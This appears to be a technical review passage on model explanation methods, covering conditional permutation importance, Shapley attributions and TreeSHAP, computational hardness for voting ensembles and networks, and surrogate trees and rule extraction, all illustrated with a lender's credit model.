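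Retraining after an ordinary shuffle can still make significance tests misleading. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that each had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the ten original features but gave no further information about the outcome. Such features should appear important in about 5% of tests at the 5% level. When they retrained the forests on shuffled noise features, the rate was well above 5% in many settings, especially with many noise features. Replacements that preserved the correlations brought the rate back to about 5%. They therefore regard realistic replacement followed by retraining as the best method, though it also takes the most computation.

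### Generating realistic replacements

Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, use a forest to produce the replacements. The model under study can be of any kind, including a network. Their method, cARFi, starts by learning how the features depend on one another:

1. Shuffle every feature separately to produce fake cases in which the features are unrelated.
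2. Train a random forest to distinguish real cases from fake ones. Its splits pick up the dependence between features.
3. Generate new fake cases by choosing a leaf and drawing each feature separately from the values inside it.
4. Train a new forest on the real cases and the new fakes, and repeat until the forest does no better than guessing.

When the process ends, the features are roughly independent within each leaf. To replace one borrower's income, cARFi gives more weight to leaves that fit the borrower's other features, chooses a leaf at random according to these weights, and draws an income from it. It does this several times for each case, averages the resulting changes in loss, and then averages across cases. cARFi uses one fitted generator for every feature, whereas the regression approach needs a separate model for each.

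Blesch and colleagues tested cARFi on a neural network, a random forest, a linear model and a support vector machine. They simulated 1,000 cases with ten correlated features whose effects ranged from zero to strong, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. For the feature with no effect, a test at the 5% level gave a false positive about 5% of the time. When a feature's effect was strong enough, the test detected it every time with all four models, except when the linear model was fitted to nonlinear data. This is good evidence that cARFi transfers between forests and networks, at least on data of this kind.

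cARFi's results depend on leaf size. With very small leaves, the replacement is often close to the original value, so the change in loss is small and the test misses some real effects. With large leaves, the replacements ignore some of the dependence between features, and false positives become slightly too common. In the twin-feature example, a leaf containing all the borrowers would reproduce ordinary shuffling, while leaves that separated the two kinds of borrower would give an importance of 0. Blesch and colleagues present this as a useful way to choose intermediate measures, but it also makes cARFi's importance scores hard to interpret without knowing the leaf size.

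Methods that aim to measure the same conditional importance can also disagree. In another simulation, five features were related to one another, but only two affected the outcome. For a random forest, ordinary shuffling gave some importance to the other three. cARFi largely corrected this and came close to the true relative importances. A method based on knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones, gave no importance to one of the two features that affected the outcome. A method that shuffles within subgroups hardly corrected the scores.

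Both research groups also studied hourly bicycle rentals. Blesch and colleagues trained forests on two-thirds of 8,645 records and found that hour, temperature and humidity became considerably less important once they conditioned on the other features. Conditioning on season alone drastically reduced temperature's importance. The working-day feature kept nearly all its importance, since neither the weather nor the time of day predicts it. Hooker and colleagues found that temperature ranked high in ordinary out-of-bag importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. An analyst who kept only the top features from the out-of-bag ranking might have chosen temperature over year, even though year was more useful alongside the other features.

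The score can also rise when an analyst conditions on another feature. Hour and temperature both became more important when Blesch and colleagues conditioned only on whether it was a working day. They attribute this to interactions, since people ride at different times on working days and holidays.

### Whether the question concerns the model or the world

The methods assign different importance to the twin features because they measure different things. The table lists the increase in squared error for x1, then x2, except where the two features change together.

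| Procedure | What it measures | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one feature freely | The model's reliance on the feature | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.125 |
| Shuffle it among matching cases | The model's reliance on what only this feature supplies | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shuffle both features together | The model's reliance on the pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop one feature and retrain | How much the learner needs the feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
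| Compare one feature alone with a constant prediction | How much the feature reveals by itself | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

These measures are easy to confuse because papers use the word "marginal" differently. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "marginal importance" for the value of a feature by itself (the last row), while Blesch and colleagues use "marginal" for ordinary shuffling (the first row). Income has a marginal importance of 0.25 under the first definition and, for model B, 0 under the second.

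Selecting features by their scores can go wrong in opposite ways. Ordinary shuffling may rank two redundant features highly, leading an analyst to keep both and discard a more useful third one. Conditional importance gives both a low score, so an analyst who discards every feature with a score of 0 would lose both income and savings, which together predict repayment perfectly. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* similarly argues that conditional shuffling can substantially underestimate importance when features are highly correlated. Removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal avoids losing both. Hooker and colleagues also recommend removing or shuffling suspected pairs together and then retraining.

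A good reply to the criticism of ordinary shuffling is that it is appropriate when the question is about the model. Fisher and colleagues describe model reliance as the effect of an intervention on the model's inputs. If an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses income, the right answer for model A is yes, but conditional shuffling would give income a score of 0. The answer matters for future applicants. After a wave of layoffs, for example, many people may have low incomes and high savings, and models A and B would treat them in opposite ways.

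Hooker and colleagues also distinguish a "model audit", which summarises a fixed model, from an attempt to learn about the relationship that produced the data. Their simulations show that ordinary shuffling can fail for the second purpose, but not that it misrepresents what a forest or network does with the altered inputs. Shapley attributions involve the same choice between changing a feature independently of the others and preserving its dependence on them.

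The reply is weaker when the altered cases are impossible rather than just absent from the data. A person can have a high income and low savings, but a model's predictions for pregnant men have no practical use and could account for much of an importance score. An auditor should check which combinations the shuffle creates and exclude the impossible ones.

Ordinary shuffling also compares each new prediction with the old outcome. If shuffling gives a low income to a borrower with high savings who repaid, nobody knows whether such a person would repay, so a rise in the measured error isn't necessarily a mistake by the model. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses income can ignore the outcomes and measure how much the predictions change. In the twin-feature example, the mean squared change equals the importance score because the models fit the data perfectly. For a less accurate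 model the two can differ, and shuffling a feature that the model uses badly may change many predictions without raising the error.

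## Shapley attributions and the cost of computing them exactly

Permutation importance averages over everyone in the data, but a refused applicant wants to know about a single prediction. Shapley attributions divide one prediction among its features. They adapt a rule from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a joint payoff among players by what each one adds. The rule applies to both forests and networks, but the computation needed to apply it exactly differs greatly between them, and even between two outputs of the same forest.

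### Sharing out one prediction

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use the example of a disease risk model that gives a score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20, so the attributions for a patient with both symptoms must add up to 60. Learning about the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80, so the fever gets 20 points and the cough gets 40. The other order reverses these numbers, and averaging the two orders gives each symptom 30. Lundberg and colleagues showed this model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points. An equal split was the most common answer.

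An older method for trees considers features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. If the tree splits on fever first, the cough gets 40 points. A second model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. The older method now gives the cough 25 points and the fever 40, so the cough's credit falls although its effect has grown. The Shapley values for the second model are 35 for the cough and 30 for the fever. Lundberg and colleagues show that impurity importance can also fall when a feature's effect grows.

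The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The attributions always add up to the prediction minus the expected prediction when no features are known.

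### Three ways to leave a feature out

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so an analyst has to decide what to enter for the unknown ones. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that a theorem singles out the Shapley value as the only rule with certain desirable properties, but that this doesn't settle how to define v. There are three main choices:

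- The baseline version takes the missing values from one reference case z, so v(S) = f(x's values for S, z's values for the rest).
- The interventional version averages this quantity over many reference cases from the data, whether or not they resemble x.
- The conditional version averages the model's predictions over cases that match x on the features in S, so v(S) = E[f(z) | z matches x on S].

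Some papers call the second version "marginal" and the third "observational". *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional attribution is the average of the baseline attributions computed for each reference case. Using the average of the reference cases as a single baseline gives the same result for linear models, but not in general.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a case identical to model A in the twin-feature example. For a borrower with a high income and high savings, x1 and x2 are both 1. Model A predicts 1 for this borrower, and its average prediction is 0.5. Once income is known, the expected prediction is 1 under both the interventional and conditional versions. If only savings are known, the interventional version still draws incomes from all borrowers,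 so the expected prediction stays at 0.5. The conditional version draws incomes only from borrowers with high savings, who all have high incomes, so the expected prediction rises to 1.

With interventional Shapley values, income therefore adds 0.5 in either order and savings add nothing. With conditional Shapley values, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25. The table lists the attribution for income first, then savings.

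| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The conditional version assigns credit to savings in model A, even though model A doesn't use savings. It gives the same attributions for all three models because it uses only their predictions for borrowers who occur in the data, and those predictions are identical.

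Baseline attributions are the simplest to compute, but they depend on the reference case. With a baseline of (1, 1), every attribution in the example would be zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against using zero for every feature, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If a data set codes women as 0 and men as 1, reversing the code changes whether men or women get a nonzero attribution for sex. An average baseline avoids this, but it gives height an attribution of zero for anyone of average height.

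### Which version to use

Suppose model A refuses an applicant with a low income and low savings. The interventional attributions are −0.5 for income and 0 for savings. The conditional attributions are −0.25 each, which might encourage her to save more even though this would not change the model's decision.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can change the input for income without changing the one for savings, even if the two are closely linked in people's lives. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know what causes what in the real world. The drawback is that the interventional version, like ordinary shuffling, relies on predictions for combinations of features that may never occur.

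*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the opposing argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That version has a coherent interpretation as the change in an observer's best guess of the prediction as the observer learns each fact about a real person. It therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

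In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the application, and they test one application suited to each. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then simulated applicants changing up to ten of their features to the average value, in the order the attributions ranked them. The predicted odds of default fell much more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

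This result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when that feature moves to the average. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition more than it tests it, but it does show what an applicant loses by following attributions that credit features the model doesn't use.

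In the second application, Chen and colleagues wanted to find which genes affect a drug's action. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional attributions, because the conditional method gave some credit to the genes the model left out. But training with a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated genes, meant that interventional attributions also shared the credit among them. A biologist could therefore address the problem by changing the model instead of the attribution method.

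The same property can help or mislead someone checking a model for bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index, and the conditional attributions still gave body mass index some importance. They suggest that this could reveal a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an analyst may wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature itself. An auditor can distinguish the cases by computing both conditional and interventional attributions. If a feature has a conditional attribution but no interventional attribution for any applicant, it is probably only correlated with features that the model uses.

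Conditional attributions are also harder to obtain. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so one has to estimate v(S) for each set of known features. Looking up matching cases in the data works badly with continuous features. If an applicant's income, savings and debts are all unique to the cent, only her own record matches, even when just one of them is known. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same attribution. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but the attributions change with the definition of "nearby".

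### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the subsets

Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and applying the Shapley formula directly to a forest would require running a case through every tree once per subset. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm instead handles one leaf at a time.

For example, the earlier tree for ten borrowers first splits off the five with high savings, who all repaid. It then divides the rest by debts into one who repaid (low debts) and four who didn't (high debts). An applicant with low savings and high debts gets a prediction of 0, compared with an average of 0.6, so the Shapley attributions divide −0.6 between savings and debts.

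When TreeSHAP reaches a split on a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases. The three leaves then contribute as follows:

1. The leaf for high savings predicts 1 and holds half the borrowers, so it contributes 0.5 to the average. The contribution drops to 0 once the applicant's savings are known. Savings get −0.5.
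2. The leaf for low savings and low debts also predicts 1. It contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 when nothing is known, 0.2 when savings are known, and 0 once debts are known. Averaging over the two orders gives savings +0.05 and debts −0.15.
3. The leaf for low savings and high debts predicts 0, so it contributes nothing.

The totals are −0.45 for savings and −0.15 for debts.

A leaf's contribution depends only on the features on its path and is a product with one factor for each of them. The weight in the Shapley formula depends only on how many features are known, so the algorithm can keep one running total for each number of known features instead of listing the subsets. It updates these totals as it moves down the tree.

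For T trees with L leaves each, depth D and M features, Lundberg and colleagues reduce the running time from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to the order of T × L × D². With 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree, depth 6 and 20 features, the first expression gives about 6.7 billion and the second gives 230,400. These figures show how the computation grows, not the exact number of operations. With 30 features, the first would be about a thousand times larger, while the second would not change. Forests grown to full depth need more computation. For 500 trees with 1,000 leaves each and depth 20, the second expression gives 200 million.

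TreeSHAP's speed depends partly on how it treats unknown features, which doesn't exactly match either the interventional or the conditional version. Suppose one of the five borrowers with high savings has high debts and the other four have low debts. A tree that splits on debts first and then on savings makes the same predictions as one that splits on savings first, but the attributions are reversed, with −0.15 for savings and −0.45 for debts. The interventional version gives −0.3 to each feature for either tree. In this example, the errors would cancel in a forest with equal numbers of both kinds of tree, but nothing ensures that they cancel in a boosted model or a single tree.

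*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a second form of TreeSHAP that computes interventional attributions from a set of reference cases. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) write in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the first form remains the most widely used because the second can require a lot of computation.

Wettenstein and colleagues also make the first form faster. If savings are known with probability p in the example above, learning the applicant's debts changes the second leaf's contribution by −0.1 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × p. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives −0.15, the Shapley value. Deeper trees give a longer polynomial in p, but evaluating it at eight well-chosen points is enough to compute the average to the precision that computers normally store.

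On a boosted model with 1,000 trees up to 16 levels deep, explaining 1,000 cases took 7.8 seconds with standard TreeSHAP and 1.3 seconds with the new method. On a model with 10,000 trees and 784 features, the times were 51.8 and 5.6 seconds. When Wettenstein and colleagues grew trees deeper than 32 levels, rounding errors kept the standard algorithm's attributions from adding up properly, while the new method stayed accurate. These errors could also affect an unpruned forest.

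### Estimates for neural networks

A network has no leaves that isolate a few features at a time, so most methods for networks estimate the Shapley values instead.

The simplest approximation is to sample random orders of the features and average each feature's contribution across them. If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 across orders, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.01. Reducing that to 0.001 takes 10,000 orders.

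KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for attributions such that, for each set S, the attributions of its members add up as closely as possible to v(S) minus the average prediction. Janzing and colleagues give the weight of each set as

(n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ].

With 20 features, KernelSHAP gives a set of one feature a weight of 0.05 and a set of ten a weight of about one millionth, because there are 184,756 sets of ten. Using every set would give the exact Shapley values, but KernelSHAP uses a sample. It usually fills in missing features without conditioning on the known ones, so as the sample grows, its estimates approach the interventional attributions rather than the conditional ones. Like random sampling, it works on any model.

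Gradient methods need fewer runs of the network but can converge to values other than the Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two: GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data, and DeepSHAP, which computes a multiplier for each unit and combines these across the network. Integrated gradients extend Shapley's idea to continuous changes, in which all the features move together from the baseline to the case, and this can give different results from switching features one at a time. For the function x1 × x2², with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 1), both features must change before the output does, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients give 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2, and using more steps along the path doesn't remove the difference.

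These errors are hard to measure because researchers rarely know a network's exact Shapley values. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) computed them for several networks and used them to test three estimators. LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than the related KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR, a recent estimator, was accurate on some data sets and much less accurate on others. Tests on tree models had not clearly revealed this weakness, so an estimator's accuracy on forests is weak evidence about its accuracy on networks.

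### Averaging and voting

In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that baseline and interventional attributions can be computed exactly in polynomial time for single trees, linear regressions and ensembles that average their trees' outputs. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result holds when the reference cases come from any finite data set, and also for some more complicated distributions.

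Conditional attributions are harder to compute. Even for a single tree, the problem is NP-hard when the feature distribution is given by a data set, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. If the features are independent, conditional and interventional attributions are the same, and both can be computed in polynomial time for these models.

Even baseline attributions are NP-hard to compute for ensembles that take a majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues prove similar results for networks with sigmoid units and for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Baseline attributions involve no data distribution, so the difficulty in these cases must come from the model.

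Averaging over trees is easy to handle because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. Each bracket in the formula is a difference between two predictions, so if the prediction is an average over trees, the difference is also an average over trees. An algorithm can therefore compute Shapley values for each tree separately and average them. TreeSHAP uses this additivity twice, first to add up leaves and then to add up trees.

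When a forest averages its trees' outputs, its Shapley attributions are the average of the trees' attributions. This doesn't generally hold for a majority vote, because each tree's effect on the result depends on how the others vote. Suppose each of five trees outputs the value of one yes-or-no feature, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three trees use income, one uses savings and one uses whether debts are low. The applicant has "yes" for all three features and the baseline has "no". Averaging gives income 0.6 and the other two features 0.2 each. Under a majority vote, income alone decides the outcome, so it gets 1 and the others get 0. If two trees use income, two use savings and one uses debts, averaging gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under a majority vote, each feature gets 1/3, because any two features form a majority and no single feature does.

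Marzouk and colleagues turn this dependence into a proof. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. They build an ensemble from any such list:

1. For each clause, make a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and an extra feature also equals 1.
2. Add m − 1 trees that always output 0.
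3. Let the 2m − 1 trees vote.

A majority requires m votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only when the extra feature is 1 and every clause holds. If the case being explained has every feature at 1 and the baseline has every feature at 0, each set of known features corresponds to one assignment, and the extra feature has a positive attribution exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. An algorithm that always computed the attribution quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Each tree needs only four features, so the difficulty doesn't come from large trees. If the same trees averaged their outputs instead of voting, the result would only reflect how many clauses each assignment satisfies, and the attribution would be easy to compute.

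The proofs for networks use weighted voting, in which a proposal passes if its supporters' weights reach a quota. Deciding whether a voter has no power to change any outcome is coNP-complete, and a single sigmoid unit can closely approximate such a vote. Bassan and colleagues find that Shapley values are hard to compute even for one linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, although they are easy to compute for a linear regression. The difficulty for the classifier depends on weights with many digits, and an algorithm can compute the values efficiently if the weights are modest whole numbers.

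Shapley values are therefore easy to compute for some outputs of a random forest and hard for others, even when the trees are the same. They are easy to compute when the forest predicts a number, because that number is an average over the trees. If 63 trees in a classification forest vote to refuse an applicant and 37 vote to accept, the 37% is also an average, so its Shapley values are easy to compute. The final verdict, "refuse", is decided by a vote, and its Shapley values are hard to compute in general. For boosted trees, Shapley values are easy to compute for the weighted sum of the trees' outputs, but hard in general for the class that the software reports after applying a threshold.

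An analyst will usually explain the share of votes rather than the verdict, which is reasonable because the share also shows how close the decision was. But the two explanations can disagree. In the first example with five trees, savings get 0.2 of the share although they can never change the verdict, so a refused applicant who wants a different verdict should not rely on the attributions for the share.

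### Restricted networks

Some kinds of network have efficient exact algorithms. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies tensor trains, which store a large table of predictions as a chain of small arrays, one for each feature. It shows how to compute interventional attributions in polynomial time when both the model and the data distribution have this form. The computation also parallelizes well. The result extends to linear models and to tree ensembles that average their trees' predictions, because both can be converted to tensor trains.

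The same paper applies the technique to binarized networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all either −1 or 1. The problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so limiting the depth doesn't help, but for any fixed width a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The degree of the polynomial grows with the width. The conversion takes time proportional to Rᵂ multiplied by a polynomial in the other dimensions, where W is the width and R is a measure of how many inputs must agree before a unit switches on. If R is 3, Rᵂ is 243 for a network 5 units wide and about 7 × 10²³ for one 50 units wide.

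This gives designers who need exact attributions a reason to prefer deep, narrow binarized networks. It offers little help with ordinary networks, which are often hundreds of units wide and have weights that can take many more values.

### Other kinds of explanation

The ranking of models by computational difficulty can change when the explanation isn't a Shapley attribution. For a single tree, checking a proposed sufficient reason (a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction) is quick, but Bassan and colleagues note that deciding whether one exists below a given size is NP-complete. The same question is easy for a linear classifier. For either model, it is easy to find the smallest set of features whose values one could change to reverse a prediction.

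All three tasks become hard for an ensemble of trees or of linear classifiers. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is the hardest. It belongs to a class of problems thought to remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

Reducing the number of models in the ensemble helps only with trees. For k trees of m leaves each, Bassan and colleagues give algorithms whose running time is roughly mᵏ for most of the tasks they study, including computing Shapley values for a voting ensemble with independent features. Three trees with 64 leaves each give 262,144 combinations of leaves, but ten give about 10¹⁸. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. With linear classifiers, checking a sufficient reason is already hard for an ensemble of two.

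A lender may not need the smallest sufficient reason. A reason that would lose its guarantee if any feature were removed might serve an applicant nearly as well, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. Researchers also translate forests into logical formulas and apply general-purpose solvers, which can be fast on particular forests, though none is known to be fast on all of them.

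### Hard problems that computers still solve

The hardness results cover only the worst case, so exact attributions may still be feasible for a particular network. Boetius and colleagues trained networks on standard tabular datasets and measured how long exact interventional attributions took with 100 reference cases. Enumerating about a million subsets, the number that 20 features produce, took 9 seconds on one graphics processor. Beyond that size, enumeration ran out of memory.

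Their own algorithm, VeriSHAP, groups the subsets by which features they include or exclude. For each group, it calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output by tracking through the layers how far each unit's value could vary. It then splits the groups and repeats the calculation until the limits on the attributions are tight enough. If the network behaves linearly within a group, the limits meet and the algorithm doesn't need to examine that group's subsets separately, so a linear model needs only one step.

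VeriSHAP found exact values for problems with up to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, subsets. The three largest took 25, 133 and 316 seconds per case. A single run of KernelSHAP was much faster but gave no estimate of its error. Repeating it 100 times with large samples, to see how much the answers varied, took 346, 123 and 351 seconds, and the repeated runs still didn't match VeriSHAP's accuracy. A lender would probably choose the estimate for a rough ranking of features, but might wait for the exact value if it had to defend a particular number in court.

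The number of features does not reliably predict how long the computation takes. VeriSHAP found the exact baseline attributions for an image of a handwritten digit in 34 seconds. The image was divided into 64 patches, which gives more than 10¹⁹ subsets, but the network's output was the same for many of them. On a table with 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bring every attribution within a margin of 10% of the network's output, but it did not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. On three other tables with fewer than 60 features, it could not find tight bounds.

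## Trees and rules that stand in for another model

TreeSHAP needs a tree's leaves, which a neural network doesn't have. An analyst can instead study trees that stand in for the network. People also look for stand-ins for forests, because a short list of rules is easier to read than 500 trees.

A stand-in can come from the model's own parts, from training a new model on its outputs, or from an exact mathematical conversion. These methods need different access to the model and offer different guarantees, though writers often call all of them "extraction".

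### Rules read from a forest's paths

Each path through a tree in a forest is already a rule. For example, one path in the lender's tree for ten borrowers is the rule "if savings are low and debts are high, predict default".

Palczewska, Markowska-Kaczmar and Neagu (2021), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, read 16 rules from a forest of three trees that classifies iris flowers into three species. One path requires a petal width of at most 1.75 cm and then of at most 0.8 cm. The first condition is redundant, so the rule shortens to "if the petal width is at most 0.8 cm, predict setosa".

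Most pruning changes which cases a rule covers, though dropping a redundant condition doesn't. inTrees, a method that Houtao Deng published in 2014, removes a condition if doing so raises the rule's error by less than a set amount. For example, the lender's rule about low savings and high debts is right about all four borrowers it covers. Without the condition on debts, it would cover all five borrowers with low savings, including the one who repaid. Its error would rise from 0 to 20%, so the condition would stay if the limit were 5%. The algorithm then gives priority to rules that are short, cover many cases and make few errors.

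Other methods select among whole rules. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, treats each rule as a yes-or-no feature and fits a weighted sum of these features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. SIRUS, which Bénard, Biau and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the rules that occur in a large share of the trees. Trees rarely repeat a rule exactly if their cut-offs can take any value, so SIRUS allows only a few cut-offs per feature and keeps the trees shallow. It is designed to produce a list of rules that stays nearly the same when the training data change slightly.

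Pruning a rule list can leave some inputs with no matching rule and others with rules that disagree. Palczewska and colleagues reduced their 16 rules to six. All three trees classify a flower with sepals 7 cm long and 3.5 cm wide and petals 4.8 cm long and 1.6 cm wide as versicolor, but none of the six remaining rules covers it. For a flower with the same petal width, but petals 5.2 cm long and sepals 6 cm long and 3 cm wide, one rule predicts versicolor and two predict virginica. A pruned list therefore needs a default prediction and a way to settle conflicts.

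RuleFit also fits its weights to the actual outcomes rather than to the forest's predictions, so the result is a new model built from the forest's rules. A lender could use it in place of the forest, but the two models may give different predictions for the same applicant, so the lender can't use RuleFit to explain a refusal the forest has already produced.

### Training a tree to imitate a black box

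A surrogate tree needs only the black box's outputs, so unlike path rules, it doesn't require a model made of trees. Craven and Shavlik designed an early method of this kind, Trepan, for neural networks in 1996. In an ordinary decision tree, each split divides the training cases, leaving fewer for choosing deeper splits. Trepan generates extra cases that satisfy the conditions on a path and labels them with the network's outputs, so it can choose even a deep split from a reasonable number of examples. It first expands the tree where the tree and the network are likely to disagree on the most cases.

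Bastani, Kim and Bastani developed the idea further in 2017. They fit a distribution to the training inputs, draw new cases from it for each branch of the tree, and label them with the black box. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step algorithm would build if it had the black box's output for every possible input.

The generated cases affect which features the tree uses. Suppose an analyst wants to imitate model B, which uses only savings. On the lender's records, a split on either income or savings reproduces B perfectly. Trepan draws each feature separately, so about half its cases would have a high income and low savings or the reverse. A split on income would match B on only half the cases, so the algorithm would correctly choose savings. A generator that preserved the link between income and savings would produce no such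 cases, and the choice between the two features would be arbitrary.

### What 95% agreement can hide

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. For categories, the usual measure is the share of cases in which both give the same answer. For numbers, it is often

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two models) / (variance of the black box's outputs).

An exact copy scores 1, and a constant equal to the black box's average output scores 0.

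A surrogate can agree with a model on average and still fail seriously on a small group. Suppose a lender's network and a surrogate tree decide on the same 1,000 applicants, and the tree has no split on employment.

| Applicants | Number | Network accepts | Tree accepts | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 900 | 540 | 540 | 900 |
| Self-employed | 100 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 600 | 950 |

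The tree's fidelity is 95%. It accepts 60% of both employed and self-employed applicants, so a regulator who read it would see equal treatment. The network accepts 60% of employed applicants but 10% of self-employed ones. In all 50 disagreements, the network refuses a self-employed applicant whom the tree accepts.

Calculating fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem, but only if the regulator thought to check employment. A more general test is to train another small tree to predict where the surrogate and the black box disagree. In this example, that tree would probably split first on employment.

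Fidelity can also be high for trivial reasons. If a network refuses only 5% of applicants, a tree that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 95% and explains none of the refusals.

### Using a forest to explain a network's predictions

An analyst who wants to apply a forest method rather than read the trees can use a random forest as the surrogate. Palczewska and colleagues did this on eight small data sets. They trained a network with one hidden layer on each, then trained a random forest to reproduce the network's predictions. The forests matched their networks on 77% to 98% of new cases, depending on the data set. A forest could match its network closely even when the network itself was often wrong. On a data set of teaching evaluations, the network was right about only 53% of new cases, but the forest agreed with it on 93%.

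They then calculated feature contributions, a version of the older method that credits features only in the order in which a tree splits on them. For the lender's applicant with low savings and high debts, the share of borrowers who repaid falls from 60% to 20% at the split on savings, so savings contribute −0.4. The share then falls to 0% at the split on debts, so debts contribute −0.2. In a forest, a feature's contribution is its average over the trees.

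Palczewska and colleagues wanted to know when such an explanation also applies to the network. For each class, they found the typical contributions among cases where the forest, the network and the true label agreed. They then assigned each new case to the class with the most similar contributions and called the explanation "certain" if the network predicted that class. For example, the network misclassified one virginica iris as versicolor, but the flower's contributions were closest to those of setosa, so the explanation was uncertain.

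Between 67% and 97% of new cases passed this test, depending on the data set and on how the researchers defined "typical". They conclude that the contributions represent the features' true importance when the network is accurate. The test is too weak to support this because it compares predicted classes, and two models can predict the same class using different features.

Suppose the network behaves like model A, which uses only income, and an analyst trains a forest on the network's outputs for the lender's records. If each split considers one randomly chosen feature, about half the trees will split on income and half on savings. For a borrower with high income and high savings, each feature then contributes 0.25. The forest matches the network's output for every borrower on record, but half of the total contribution comes from savings, which the network ignores.

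The test also does not reliably pick out correct predictions. On a German credit data set, the better version marked 180 of 200 explanations as certain, but 35 of those were for wrong predictions.

### Converting a network into a tree

Some networks can be converted exactly into trees, so in principle an analyst can avoid approximation. The conversion relies on ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so its output is a single weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

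The earlier network that computes a ramp from savings needs two such units:

output = 0.00025 × max(0, savings − 1,000) − 0.00025 × max(0, savings − 5,000).

Below $1,000, both units are off and the output is 0. Between $1,000 and $5,000, only the first is on, and the output is 0.00025 × (savings − 1,000). Above $5,000, both are on and the output is 1. A tree can represent this exactly by testing whether savings exceed $1,000 and, if so, whether they exceed $5,000. Its leaves contain formulas instead of fixed predictions.

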